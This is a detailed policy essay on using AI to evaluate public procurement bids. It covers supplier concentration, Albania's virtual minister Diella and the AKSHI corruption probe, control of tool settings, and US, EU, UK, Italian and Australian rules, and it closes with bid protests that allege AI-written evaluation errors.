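Suppose a city awards ten lots of equal value, and a ranking tool puts supplier A first in six, B in three and C in one. The table compares that result with the outcome under a cap of three lots per supplier.

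| Supplier | Lots without a cap | Share squared | Lots with a cap of three | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3,600 | 3 | 900 |
| B | 3 | 900 | 3 | 900 |
| C | 1 | 100 | 3 | 900 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| **Total** | **10** | **4,600** | **10** | **2,800** |

The cap takes three lots away from A. If each lot costs about €40,000 and the next-best bids are each €2,000 higher, the city pays €6,000 more, or about 1.5% of the total. In return, it would have to replace three contracts instead of six if A went bankrupt.

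A tool that scores bids one at a time can't enforce this cap. It may correctly score A's bid for lot 7 at 91 points and B's at 88, but the right winner depends on how many lots A already has, and that information isn't in either bid. The city needs a running total of each bidder's awards. An ordinary program can keep that total and block a fourth award to A, however high its bid scores.

The running total also has to be used with the published rule on which lots a firm keeps when it wins more than the cap allows. Suppose a caterer comes first in all three school-meal lots, with a lead of six points in the north, one in the centre and four in the south, and the cap is two. If the city awards the lots in numerical order and the south is last, the caterer loses the south, and the official who numbered the lots has influenced the result. If the city chooses the permitted combination with the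 highest total score, the caterer loses the centre, where its lead is smallest. With ten lots and several capped suppliers there are many combinations, and software can compare them far more reliably than a person.

Supplier A could also avoid the cap by bidding through a second company with the same owner. The tender documents should therefore state whether the cap applies to each company or each group. To count by group, the program needs ownership data.

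Even if one caterer holds 70% of the city's catering work across separate tenders, the city can't reject the caterer's winning bid in the next tender for that reason. It can take that share into account earlier, when it decides how large the lots should be and whether to limit how many one bidder can win.

### How AI might favour established suppliers

A model trained on past awards could turn a modest preference for established firms into a strong one. Suppose officials used to choose an established caterer over an equally good newcomer in 70% of cases. A model trained to predict the winner would learn that established firms are more likely to win. If the tool always recommended the likelier winner and officials followed it, established firms would win all of these contests. The next version of the model would train on data in which no newcomer had won one.

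Training a model on how well suppliers performed would be better than training it on who won, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. The city knows whether its past caterers delivered on time, but not how the ones it turned down would have performed. To learn more, it has to award contracts to some newcomers, and small lots are a cheap way to do that.

An LLM not trained on the city's awards can have the same effect if an official gives it three winning bids as examples of good answers, because all three may come from large firms with professional bid-writing teams.

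A firm can also be shut out of a whole market when many buyers rely on the same model, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. Suppose 20 cities each have a 20% chance of unfairly marking down a good new caterer. If their mistakes are independent, about four cities will do so, and the caterer can find work in the other 16. If all 20 use the same model, there is a 20% chance that every city will mark it down. The average number of mistakes is four in both cases, but the shared model is far more likely to exclude the caterer everywhere.

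Both effects are conjecture for public tenders, and the related measurements come from older technology. Online procurement in Indonesia helped firms that had already won consulting work to win again, and a few suppliers took much of the revenue on ChileCompra's platform. These results show that digital buying can favour established firms, but not that AI worsens this. A better test would compare supplier concentration (the HHI, measured by contract value) in offices before and after they adopt a tool, and in similar offices that haven't adopted it.

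### Tools that could help small firms

AI can also bring more suppliers into a market. Paraguay's tool for small firms looks for features common to past tenders that suited them, then flags similar upcoming tenders. The US Defense Department's matching system compares a small business's profile with a contract's requirements, according to the Open Contracting Partnership.

In the United States, such matching could change which rules apply to a purchase. If an official knows of only one small firm that can do the job, the reservation for small businesses may not apply. A tool that finds a second capable small firm could lead the agency to reserve the contract.

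The weakness of the Paraguayan method is that it relies on past procurement. If the city had always bought bread in one large contract, small bakeries would never have won it, and the tool would be unlikely to flag the next one. The tool might therefore direct small firms to the tenders they already enter and miss those that exclude them through poor design. Its developers could check this by counting how many of the small firms that respond to a flag are first-time bidders, and how many of those win.

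The evidence for the American system and for South Africa's reported scoring tool is equally thin, because the Open Contracting Partnership's only source for either is an item on ResearchGate. The South African tool is supposed to apply Black economic empowerment criteria consistently across large numbers of awards.

Consistency in this area may not need AI. South Africa's 2022 procurement regulations gave 80 points for price and 20 for specific goals in most tenders up to R50 million. These goals could include buying from people disadvantaged by past discrimination. If the tender documents fix the points for each goal, a simple program can award them once someone has verified the supplier's status. A model that combined those points with a judgement of competence would make it harder for a losing firm to see which of the two had made it lose.

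### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a virtual assistant called Diella would become minister for public procurement. Rama promised "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption", according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). The system was supposed to assess each bid independently and objectively.

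Diella had started that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the portal, developed it with Microsoft and reports directly to Rama, according to Anliker in the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. The prime minister's office credited the chatbot with 972,000 interactions and 36,000 issued documents before its promotion, Transitions reported. These figures suggest that many people used it to obtain official papers, but issuing papers is very different from judging bids for a road contract.

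Since then, most of Diella's visible work as a minister has been to appear on screens. The avatar addressed parliament in September 2025 and has featured at events in Albania and abroad. It later presented a new model of centralised purchasing by video, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, reported in February that Diella was technically still a chatbot. An IT expert, Besmir Semanaj, told Shehu there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. (The court case in the title concerns an actor who says the government used her face and voice for the minister without her consent. The government rejects the claim.)

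The timetable for real procurement work is unclear. The economy minister aimed to bring AI into public procurement by the autumn of the following year, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, an undated release from the government's Media and Information Agency. But the same minister promised a start within the autumn, according to a headline of 7 October 2026 in Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*.

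By mid-November, Rama was saying that the country was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system. In a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said Diella was being prepared to offer algorithms for every stage and would oversee technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. The agency's summary adds that people will still make the decisions, which is more modest and more sensible than the promise of independent assessment. A second assistant, Gjoni, is to join Diella in the system, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

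Rama also gave figures to show that Albanian procurement is already fairly open. Only 23% of contracts drew a single bid in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the EU, and small and medium-sized firms won 93% of contracts, compared with 46% in the EU. The second comparison counts contracts regardless of their value. If small firms won 93 contracts of €50,000 each and large firms won seven of €5 million each, the small firms would have 93% of the contracts but about 12% of the value. Rama acknowledged that Albania's economy has a different structure from the EU's, which probably explains much of the gap.

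### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors, known as SPAK, announced measures against eight people in an investigation of AKSHI's tenders. A court placed the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported that prosecutors suspected both of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's purchases. Prosecutors also alleged that the group used threats and violence to make competing firms withdraw appeals, and that three businessmen helped with false invoices and sham bids.

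No court has ruled on these allegations. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), summarising an investigation by the journalism network OCCRP, reported in August that authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money. Prosecutors had charged the director, her deputy and two technology company owners, but had not indicted anyone. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

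On 26 August 2026, police arrested Ergys Agasi, a businessman whom prosecutors describe as one of the group's leaders. He had spent eight months in hiding, according to the investigative network *BIRN* (2026). His lawyer denies that Agasi took part in tenders or handled the finances, and has asked for the full case file, according to *Arrestimi i Ergys Agasit, flet avokati Maks Haxhia* (2026).

Albania's High Court has replaced the former director's house arrest with a duty to report to the prosecutors' office twice a month, and she may not leave the country, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. She was still reporting there on 17 November, according to Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026), and there was no news of a trial. A day earlier, in a separate case, prosecutors had sent a case against the former deputy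 prime minister, Belinda Balluku, to court, according to Kalemi's *SPAK përfundon hetimet ndaj Belinda Ballukut, dosja dërgohet për gjykim në GJKKO* (2026).

If the allegations are true, an impartial scoring tool would have prevented little of the harm. Fair scoring does not help a firm that withdraws its appeal because someone has threatened its owner. OCCRP reported that prosecutors suspect someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Sham bids would also make Rama's figure for single bidding less reassuring, because a tender with one real bidder and one fake one counts as having two.

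The investigation shows why it matters who controls a system like Diella, though it doesn't show that anyone tampered with it. Someone could configure such a system to ignore certain signs of corruption, and an agency under investigation for rigging its own purchases would be a poor choice to guard against that.

### Who controls the settings

Suppose 50 towns each hold four tenders a year, and a panel of three scores every bid. A firm that wants to cheat in all 200 tenders has to corrupt at least one evaluator in each. An evaluator who adds six undeserved points raises the panel's average by only two, and the other members may question the score. If all the towns rely on one AI tool's scores, the firm has to corrupt only the person who writes the tool's instructions.

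An innocent-looking change to the tool's instructions could put newcomers at a disadvantage. The published criterion might be "reliable delivery", worth 20 points, while the instructions tell the tool to reserve six of those points for caterers with five years of municipal work. Newcomers could then get at most 14, even though the tender documents never mentioned municipal experience. Choosing the example bids, setting the score at which a supplier gets a warning, or deciding which past contracts the model trains on can have the same effect.

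Control over data matters too. Rama's plan would give each business a virtual file that draws on more than 40 public registers and passes through Diella. This would spare firms a lot of paperwork, but if the system wrongly showed that a builder had no licence, the builder could face the same problem in every tender. Builders who submit their own certificates at least know what the buyer has received.

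In Albania, much of this control falls under the prime minister, because AKSHI answers to him. A central purchasing body is also taking over buying for ministries, and Rama wants local governments to use it too. Central purchasing can be cheaper and more professional, but the danger is that the people who choose what to buy, run the software and investigate its mistakes all depend on the same superior.

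There is a reasonable case for central control. One set of instructions is easier to inspect than the habits of 150 evaluators, and a correction to it applies to every later tender. A central team can also afford tests that a small town can't. These benefits depend on someone outside the team being able to see the instructions and object to them.

Separation of duties usually leaves out the person who configures the software. An authority could extend it like this:

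| Task | Who does it | What that person may not also do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and publish the award criteria | The buying department | Edit the tool's instructions |
| Write the instructions and set the thresholds | A tool administrator | Approve the changes or score bids |
| Approve changes | An official with a different superior | Write the changes |
| Correct supplier records | The office that keeps the register | Take part in the tender |
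| Score bids and recommend a winner | The evaluators | Change settings during the tender |

The official who approves a change needs to see its effects as well as a description of it. The administrator could run the old and new instructions on the same 50 past tenders and show which winners would change. If the new version moved eight contracts to one supplier and raised the HHI, the official could ask why. There may be a good reason, such as correcting an earlier mistake. A log of who changed what would help an auditor check the answer later.

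Requiring two signatures does little good if both officials fear the same boss. In Albania, the approving official would need to work outside AKSHI and preferably outside the prime minister's control. A small town may have only two procurement staff, so it could ask a neighbouring town or a regional audit office to approve changes.

### Dependence on a few AI companies

The vendor can also change how a tool behaves. If it replaces the underlying model overnight, a bid that scored 24 on Monday might score 22 on Tuesday. A contract can require the vendor to give notice and keep the same version available until a tender ends, but an authority with no alternative supplier will find such terms hard to negotiate and harder to enforce. The authority may also have to use what it has already bought. The engineer who reviewed Veterans Affairs contracts, for example, used an older model because the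 department had a contract for it.

Counting vendors can hide this dependence. If five firms each supply 20% of a country's procurement tools, the HHI is 2,000. If four of the five build their tools on the same company's LLM, the HHI for the underlying models is 6,800 (80² + 20²). A city that switched from one of those four firms to another might find the same bias in the new tool, because both tools rely on the same company's LLM.

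UK public bodies have signed more than 280 AI contracts without any competitive process since Labour came to power, according to the campaign group Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026). It uses data from Sell to State, a procurement intelligence firm, and puts the contracts' total value at over £500 million. Another 42 contracts had only limited competition. Many of the contracts went to large American companies such as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

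These figures cover AI purchases of every kind, not just tools for procurement, and awarding a contract without competition isn't necessarily unlawful. Good Law Project itself reports that the law didn't require a tender for 60% of the contracts in the data, because they were worth less than the threshold. It adds that thresholds can be as high as £5.2 million, but the £5.2 million threshold applies to defence and security works, which would rarely include an AI service.

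The average contract was worth about £1.8 million, so a few large ones probably account for much of the total. The biggest is a deal with the consultancies KPMG and Ernst & Young to train civil servants in AI, leadership and management. This deal creates little dependence on any AI model.

The count also misses some contracts, because Sell to State searched the descriptions for words such as "AI" and "LLM" and left out long-term agreements with pre-approved suppliers. Good Law Project says the figures therefore exclude a £240 million Ministry of Defence contract with the data company Palantir, and it regards its total as a conservative estimate. The total may be conservative for contracts awarded without competition, but the published figures don't give each supplier's share, so nobody can use them to calculate an HHI or tell whether the market is becoming more concentrated.

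Even a small direct award can give the vendor an advantage over later rivals. After a year, the vendor may hold the city's instructions, test cases and staff corrections, and a rival would have to start without them. The city can reduce that advantage by requiring the vendor to hand over all of this in a usable form when the contract ends. It can also run a sample of old tenders through a second model every year. If the two models disagree about many of the winners, the city has reason to check its tool, and the second model could serve as a replacement.

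## What do current rules require of officials who use AI?

Officials in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia may use AI to help evaluate bids, and they seldom have to tell the bidders. Italy is an exception, because its procurement code gives bidders a right to know about automated decisions that affect them. An official or an authority must still answer for the award, whatever software they used. Whether anyone has to test the tool first often depends on how the agency classifies it.

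### The missing American rule

According to Federal News Network, the FAR still had no rule on AI in bid evaluation in late October 2026, when industry and legal experts urged the FAR Council to set standards. The council could add them as it turns the rewritten FAR into formal regulations. Government Executive (2026) reported in June that the proposed rule for Part 15, which governs competitive proposals and the choice of a winner, had not yet been issued. But the rewrite aims to remove requirements, and new duties for evaluators would conflict with that aim.

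An older rule, FAR 15.308, covers part of the gap. The official who picks the winner, called the source selection authority (SSA), may use reports that others prepared, but the decision "shall represent the SSA's independent judgment". The official must also document the reasons, including why a better bid is worth a higher price. The section number is changing, and the Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 15 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026) puts the source selection decision at 15.205.

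It is less clear whether an official can rely on an AI report as they would on a colleague's. In *Abdicated Judgment*, Tillipman imagines an understaffed official who reads a tool's fifty-page report, sees no obvious mistakes and adopts it as the agency's decision. Officials have always relied on evaluation teams without repeating all their work, but they can ask a colleague why a bid got a low rating and send the analysis back if the answer is poor. A commercial tool's licence may keep the agency from examining how the software weighed the bids, and an LLM's own explanation can't replace that examination.

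Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, would allow the tools but proposes that they give reasons a person can read, follow the published criteria, link each conclusion to the bid, and let evaluators question, change or reject their output. If a tool gives a caterer credit for monthly dietitian visits, for example, it should cite the page of the bid where the caterer promises them and the criterion they count toward. The official would still have to compare the bids and explain the choice.

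These conditions would be a good start for a FAR rule, but a summary that left out the dietitian could still meet all of them. The rule would also have to require someone to read the full bids, or require tests that show how much the tool leaves out.

Agencies may struggle to get even these terms from vendors. Tillipman points out that the government's largest civilian buying agency has signed enterprise-wide agreements with leading AI firms at below-market prices, on standard commercial terms. Such terms often restrict access to training data, model documentation and internal logs, so an agency that later needs to know how a tool treated a bid may have no contractual right to find out.

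### What the White House requires

The main federal rules on agencies' own use of AI come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB director Vought (2025) told agencies in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21) to adopt AI faster but to take extra care with "high-impact" uses. The memorandum doesn't cover software that follows only rules written by people, so it excludes a program that checks page limits but covers an LLM that summarises bids.

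A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, health and safety, and a person's or organisation's access to "critical government resources or services". An agency must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact uses. The right-hand column gives examples of how these practices could apply to a tool that summarises bids.

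| Minimum practice | Possible meaning for a tool that summarises bids |
|---|---|
| Test before use | Run it on old bids and count omissions and inventions |
| Assess the impact | Record its purpose, data, costs and likely effects; have someone outside the development team review them; have an official sign for the risk |
| Monitor it | Repeat the tests when the vendor changes the model |
| Train the users | Show evaluators what it tends to miss |
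| Keep human oversight | Give evaluators the time and authority to overrule it |
| Offer a remedy | Let an affected bidder ask for a human review or appeal |
| Invite feedback | Let evaluators and the public report problems |

The agency must test the tool even if the vendor keeps the model secret. If it has no access to the code or data, it must test the tool another way, for instance by sending it queries and studying the answers.

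Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Pilots of limited scale and duration are also exempt if that officer certifies them, although the agency must still apply the practices "where practicable". The exemption for pilots matters in procurement because many of the tools are pilots, and a pilot can influence a real award.

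Vought's memorandum gives bidders little direct protection. It doesn't require an agency to tell them about its AI, and according to a footnote, it creates no rights for the public. An agency may adapt an existing appeals process to provide the remedy, which in procurement would presumably mean a bid protest. Using an existing process is reasonable, but a bidder who doesn't know about the AI has little reason to mention it in a protest.

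For officials who don't use high-impact AI tools, the most relevant rule is probably their agency's own policy on generative AI. M-25-21 gave every agency 270 days to write one that sets terms for acceptable use. The memorandum lets each agency decide whether, for example, to forbid pasting a bid into a private chatbot account or to require evaluators to record which tool they used.

### The dispute over "high-impact"

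David Timm, a lawyer who represents contractors in bid protests, believes agencies avoid the high-impact label to save themselves trouble. In *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, he sees "no doubt" that evaluating bids with generative AI qualifies as high-impact. A tool might rank proposals, assign strengths and weaknesses, or lead an agency to disqualify a bid for missing a requirement, all of which can affect who wins.

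Timm reviewed the AI inventories that civilian agencies published in 2026 and found more than 50 uses of generative AI, agents or language processing in procurement or administrative work. Agencies had labelled only one as high-impact, a Veterans Affairs system for adjudicating claims and making financial decisions. His most persuasive counterexample to this labelling is a Department of Health and Human Services tool for "assisting reviews and co-drafting technical evaluation documents". Drafting the findings behind an award can affect the result more than drafting emails can.

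The wording of M-25-21 gives agencies a better defence than Timm allows. The memorandum lists purposes for which AI is presumed to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, deciding eligibility for benefits and hiring federal staff. Procurement isn't on the list, though the list isn't exhaustive. Under another footnote, AI can be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the decision. Almost any tool used in an evaluation could affect who wins, and even a page counter could do so if it miscounted, so an effect on the award can't be enough by itself to make a tool high-impact.

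The decision must also affect one of the listed interests. Timm writes about effects on contractors and government spending, but the definition doesn't mention spending. A company has no civil right to win a catering contract, and whether the contract is a "critical government resource" is debatable. An agency could therefore argue that even a tool that picked the winner was not high-impact. The phrase "other programs" elsewhere in the definition might be broad enough to prevent that result, which would be strange for a memorandum about public trust.

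Vought wrote that a use of AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so what officials do with the output matters more than who signs the decision. If a tool reports that a bid lacks an insurance certificate, and the agency rejects the bid without checking, the output is clearly a principal basis for the rejection. The output is probably not a principal basis if evaluators read every bid and record their scores before they see the tool's analysis. Evaluators who read only an AI summary depend on it for everything they know about the bid, even if the agency calls the tool an assistant.

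Some of Timm's evidence is weaker than it looks. Not all of the 50 uses are evaluation tools, and some may be labelled correctly. He also cites a June 2026 report by the VA's inspector general, which criticised the department for not labelling its chatbot, VA GPT, as high-impact. The inspector general rejected the view of VA leaders, who had "equated use of AI chat tools to using a search engine". But the report was about clinical use, and the memorandum's list includes diagnosis and treatment. The report shows that an agency can mislabel a general chatbot, but not that using one to evaluate bids is high-impact.

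### What the public inventory leaves out

The label also determines how much the public learns. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* requires agencies to report on testing, independent review, monitoring and staff training only for fully deployed high-impact uses. An agency that decides its evaluation tool isn't high-impact doesn't have to report whether anyone tested it.

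Agencies may also report some common uses collectively, including writing first drafts and summarising long reports. They must list high-impact uses separately, so whether they can report an evaluator's use of a general assistant to summarise a 300-page bid collectively depends on whether that use is labelled high-impact. Agencies need to include retired tools in only one more inventory, which probably explains why the GSA's bid-evaluation tool, CALI, no longer appears in its latest list. The guidance forbids agencies to withhold a use merely to avoid embarrassment.

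M-25-21 exempts the Defense Department from listing its individual AI uses in the inventory, although the department increasingly uses AI in what Defense One calls "high-impact" bid evaluations. The memo exempts only intelligence agencies from the minimum practices, and it excludes AI that forms part of a national security system. Timm treats the department as exempt from OMB's requirements in general, which is broader than the memo's text. Under that text, the Army would probably have to test a tool for evaluating office-cleaning bids if the tool were high-impact, but no public list would show the tool or the test.

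The few solicitations that warn bidders about AI evaluation all come from the Defense Department, according to Timm. In many other procurements, the solicitation doesn't mention AI-assisted evaluation, National Law Review reports. Even when bidders are told that AI may be used, they may not be able to see what it wrote. According to a Special Operations Command notice quoted by Burr & Forman, "any generated report data is not saved".

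M-25-21 does not require agencies to disclose high-impact uses of AI in their solicitations, although Timm believes civilian agencies are breaking such a duty. The companion memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers AI that agencies acquire. Any disclosure duty in it would most naturally apply when an agency buys an evaluation tool, not whenever it uses the tool to buy something else. On that reading, a civilian agency could obey both memoranda without telling a caterer that software had summarised its bid.

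### The European Union and Italy

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on high-risk uses, which Annex III lists by field, such as education, policing and migration. Evaluating companies' bids isn't on the list. The closest entries concern individuals, including tools that decide who qualifies for essential public benefits or that select people for jobs, so they don't cover a tool that compares two catering companies. A tool that ranks individual freelance translators is harder to classify, because the employment entry also refers to access to self-employment.

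Even if the EU added public procurement to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, some procurement tools could still be exempt. Article 6 exempts listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as some tools that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person to assess. A city could argue that its AI summaries only prepare material for the evaluation, much as an American agency can argue that such summaries aren't a principal basis for the evaluation.

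The Act originally applied the high-risk duties to the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. An amending package that the Commission proposed in November 2025 moves that date to December 2027. The delay makes little difference to ordinary bid evaluation, because Annex III does not list it.

A few general duties do apply to procurement offices. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, people must normally be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, so a supplier who asks one about a tender should know that no official is answering. The article also requires disclosure of some AI-written text that informs the public, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Article 4, as adopted, requires organisations that use AI to make sure their staff understand it well enough, although the Commission has proposed weakening that duty. EU data protection law restricts fully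 automated decisions about individuals, so a caterer who trades under her own name might be able to rely on it, but a catering company can't.

The procurement directive doesn't mention AI in evaluation, but authorities must treat bidders equally, publish their criteria and give reasons for their decisions whatever tools they use. The Commission's proposed replacement sets a minimum weight for quality, which could increase the part of the score that depends on reading and judging text. This is the work for which officials are most tempted to use an LLM, and for which its output is hardest to check.

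Albert Sanchez-Graells, a procurement law scholar at the University of Bristol, doubts that public buyers can regulate the government's use of AI through their contracts. In his 2024 book on digital technologies and public procurement, he argues that buyers lack the necessary skills and independence, and that a separate authority should approve uses of AI in the public sector. The argument is especially strong for AI in procurement itself, because the office that buys the tool also benefits from the time it saves. But approval would take time, and a small town shouldn't have to wait months for permission to use a tool that checks whether bidders attached the right forms. An approval system would therefore need a faster process for simple tools.

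Article 30 of Italy's 2023 public contracts code encourages authorities to automate their work where possible, including with AI, but sets conditions. Bidders have a right to know about automated decisions that concern them and to receive meaningful information about the logic involved. A person must be able to check, confirm or overturn the decision. Authorities must also take measures against errors and discrimination, and publish a list of the technology they use. Under Italy's 2025 AI law, AI may only support an official's decision, and the official remains solely responsible for it.

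An authority can easily explain the logic of a program that enforces a cap on lots, but an LLM's nutrition score is much harder to explain, and a general description of how language models work wouldn't help the losing caterer. The Italian rule also refers to automated decisions, so an authority might claim it doesn't cover a tool that only summarises bids.

### The United Kingdom and Australia

The UK's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, doesn't mention AI either. Whether or not they use software, authorities must assess tenders against the published criteria and give bidders a summary of the assessment.

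The government's procurement policy note on AI, first issued in 2024 and now numbered 017, deals largely with bidders. It lets authorities ask suppliers whether they used AI to write their bids, but the answers are for information only and are not scored. It also advises authorities to check suppliers' claims, for example through presentations or site visits, and to stop suppliers from using confidential government information to train AI. These precautions are sensible, but the note does not address whether evaluators may use an LLM to score bids.

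The government's AI Playbook of 2025 fills some of the gap by calling for meaningful human control "at the right stages", but it is general guidance and doesn't identify those stages for a tender. Central departments must also publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. Most anti-fraud tools had not complied with this standard. Even a complete record describes a tool only in general terms, so a caterer can't learn from it whether the department used the tool on a particular bid.

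Australia's federal policy on the responsible use of AI in government works mainly through agencies' internal controls. Agencies must name officials who are accountable for AI and publish a statement on how they use it. A second version, in effect since December 2025, adds impact assessments for certain uses. Separately, an official with delegated authority must approve the spending. The policy does not specifically require agencies to tell bidders about an AI tool used to evaluate bids. Australia's model contract clauses, by contrast, let agencies require suppliers to get approval before using AI to deliver a service.

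### Duties on bidders and duties on buyers

The table compares the rules for a tool that helps to evaluate companies' bids.

| | May officials use AI? | Must they tell bidders? | Who must decide? | Must they test the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Yes; no FAR rule on it | No clear duty | The source selection authority, using independent judgment | Yes, if it is high-impact |
| EU | Yes | No general duty | The authority; national law settles which official | No specific duty for bid evaluation |
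| Italy | Yes; the code encourages automation | Yes, about automated decisions | A person who can overturn the result | Must take measures against errors |
| UK | Yes | No, though some tools need a public record | The authority; guidance calls for human control | Guidance only |
| Australia | Yes | No specific duty | An official with delegated authority | Impact assessment for certain uses |

Outside Italy, almost no rules require buyers to disclose their use of AI, while bidders face a growing number of questions about theirs. On 1 October 2026, the GSA issued AI contract terms that its buyers can use before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The terms took effect on 19 October and included changes that some industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Timm had criticised the June draft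 because it required costly disclosures from contractors that use generative AI in their work, but none from the GSA about its own tools.

Contractors also have reasons to use more AI. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration chose a firm that planned to keep documents up to date with Google's Gemini, even at a 15% price premium. The award criteria didn't mention AI, but the Government Accountability Office found the firm's plan sufficiently related to them, according to Timm. Promising to use AI can therefore help a firm win a contract, even though it may have to answer questions about its AI use in other tenders.

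Some of the imbalance in disclosure between bidders and agencies is defensible. A buyer needs to know whether a contractor will put government data into an outside chatbot, and officials already have legal duties that private firms don't. Agencies may also fear that disclosing their own use of AI will encourage protests or lead bidders to write for the software instead of the evaluators. But the Department of Commerce (2026) argues that bidders should disclose their use of AI because evaluators may otherwise not understand what drives a proposal's outcomes. The same reasoning applies to a bidder who receives a low score from an evaluation that used AI.

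Authorities could close much of the gap without waiting for new laws. They could add a few lines to the tender documents stating which tool they will use, for which tasks, and whether an evaluator will read every bid in full. Bidders could then ask about errors while authorities still had time to correct them.

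## Can auditors and losing bidders check what the AI did?

A losing bidder can often check whether a criticism of its bid is true, but it usually can't find out whether software wrote the criticism. US agencies have no clear duty to keep an evaluation tool's output or show it to bidders, and without that output a bidder has little chance of proving that AI misled the evaluators. Auditors have better access to agency files, but they can't examine output that nobody saved. As of July 2026, no American bid protest had led to a ruling on the merits of an AI claim, according to Timm. The case most likely to lead to one concerns a missile range in New Mexico.

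### The White Sands contract

In May 2025, the US Army asked for bids to provide engineering support at White Sands Missile Range for up to five and a half years. Southwest Range Services, which already did this work, bid against TRAX International and a third firm.

The Army used a best-value tradeoff in which the most important criterion, mission capability, had two parts. Management and staffing counted for significantly more than continuity of operations, which covered the move to the new contract. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) sets out the results:

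| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Management and staffing | Outstanding: 1 significant strength, 2 strengths | Outstanding: 2 significant strengths, 4 strengths |
| Continuity of operations | Good: 2 strengths, 1 weakness | Outstanding: 3 significant strengths |
| Mission capability overall | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
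| Small business participation | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| Evaluated cost | $419,992,258 | $449,372,096 |

The two firms had the same overall ratings, so the choice depended on the individual strengths. The source selection authority, the official who picks the winner, judged Southwest Range technically superior and worth an extra $29.4 million, or about 7% more than TRAX's bid. (The contract reimburses the firm's costs and adds a fixed fee, so the Army may end up paying more or less than these estimates.)

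TRAX protested to the GAO. Among other things, it disputed the one weakness the Army had assigned to its proposal, for planning to reorganise the current staff by mirroring the range's own structure. TRAX said its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section, and that the relevant section contained no such plan. The Army conceded that it had "errantly assigned" the weakness.

The GAO still denied the protest on 14 May 2026. A protester has to show competitive prejudice, meaning that it would have had a substantial chance of winning without the error. The official had listed the weakness when comparing the bids, but had not mentioned it when explaining why Southwest Range's bid was better. The weakness also belonged to the less important part of the criterion. Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* attributes the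 phrase "harmless error" to the GAO, but the GAO was quoting the Army before reaching the same conclusion.

The GAO also checked strengths that TRAX disputed against the bids. TRAX argued that the Army had credited Southwest Range with keeping 100% of the current staff when its proposal said 97%. The GAO found that the 97% referred to the start of the old contract in 2019, and that elsewhere the proposal made keeping the entire workforce a priority. This check works equally well whether a person or an LLM wrote the finding, because the evidence is in the bid.

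The GAO's decision doesn't mention AI, but TRAX made AI a prominent part of its case when it sued in the US Court of Federal Claims in late July. TRAX calls the weakness "a classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the evaluation board checked. The Army says the source selection authority did not use AI, according to Federal News Network, but TRAX says the Army "refused to say" whether the board did. Whether the board used AI matters because TRAX also alleges that the source selection authority simply adopted the board's findings. The Army declined to comment to Defense One.

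The use of AI is therefore an allegation, and the known facts fit a human mistake just as well. Either a tired evaluator or an LLM could have taken the word "mirroring" from one section and applied it to another. TRAX complains of "made-up references" to its proposal, but by its own account the proposal contained the word, so the weakness wasn't entirely invented.

The weakness alone is also not much of a reason to change the award, because without it Southwest Range would still have five significant strengths to TRAX's one. TRAX has a better argument if a tool did write the false weakness, because the same tool might have written the strengths too. The GAO found support for the strengths that TRAX disputed, but checking Southwest Range's strengths against its bid can't reveal a strength that a tool missed in TRAX's bid. The GAO's decision doesn't bind the court, which doesn't appear to have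 ruled yet.

### Why an AI claim is hard to prove

Salient CRGT, an IT contractor, made a similar allegation after losing a contract for the cloud services behind the government's system for vetting personnel. It said the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had relied on AI instead of its evaluators. The agency replied that "human evaluators" had assessed the bids. Salient didn't respond to that in its next filing, so the GAO treated the AI allegations as abandoned and dismissed them in a footnote to its decision, *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026).

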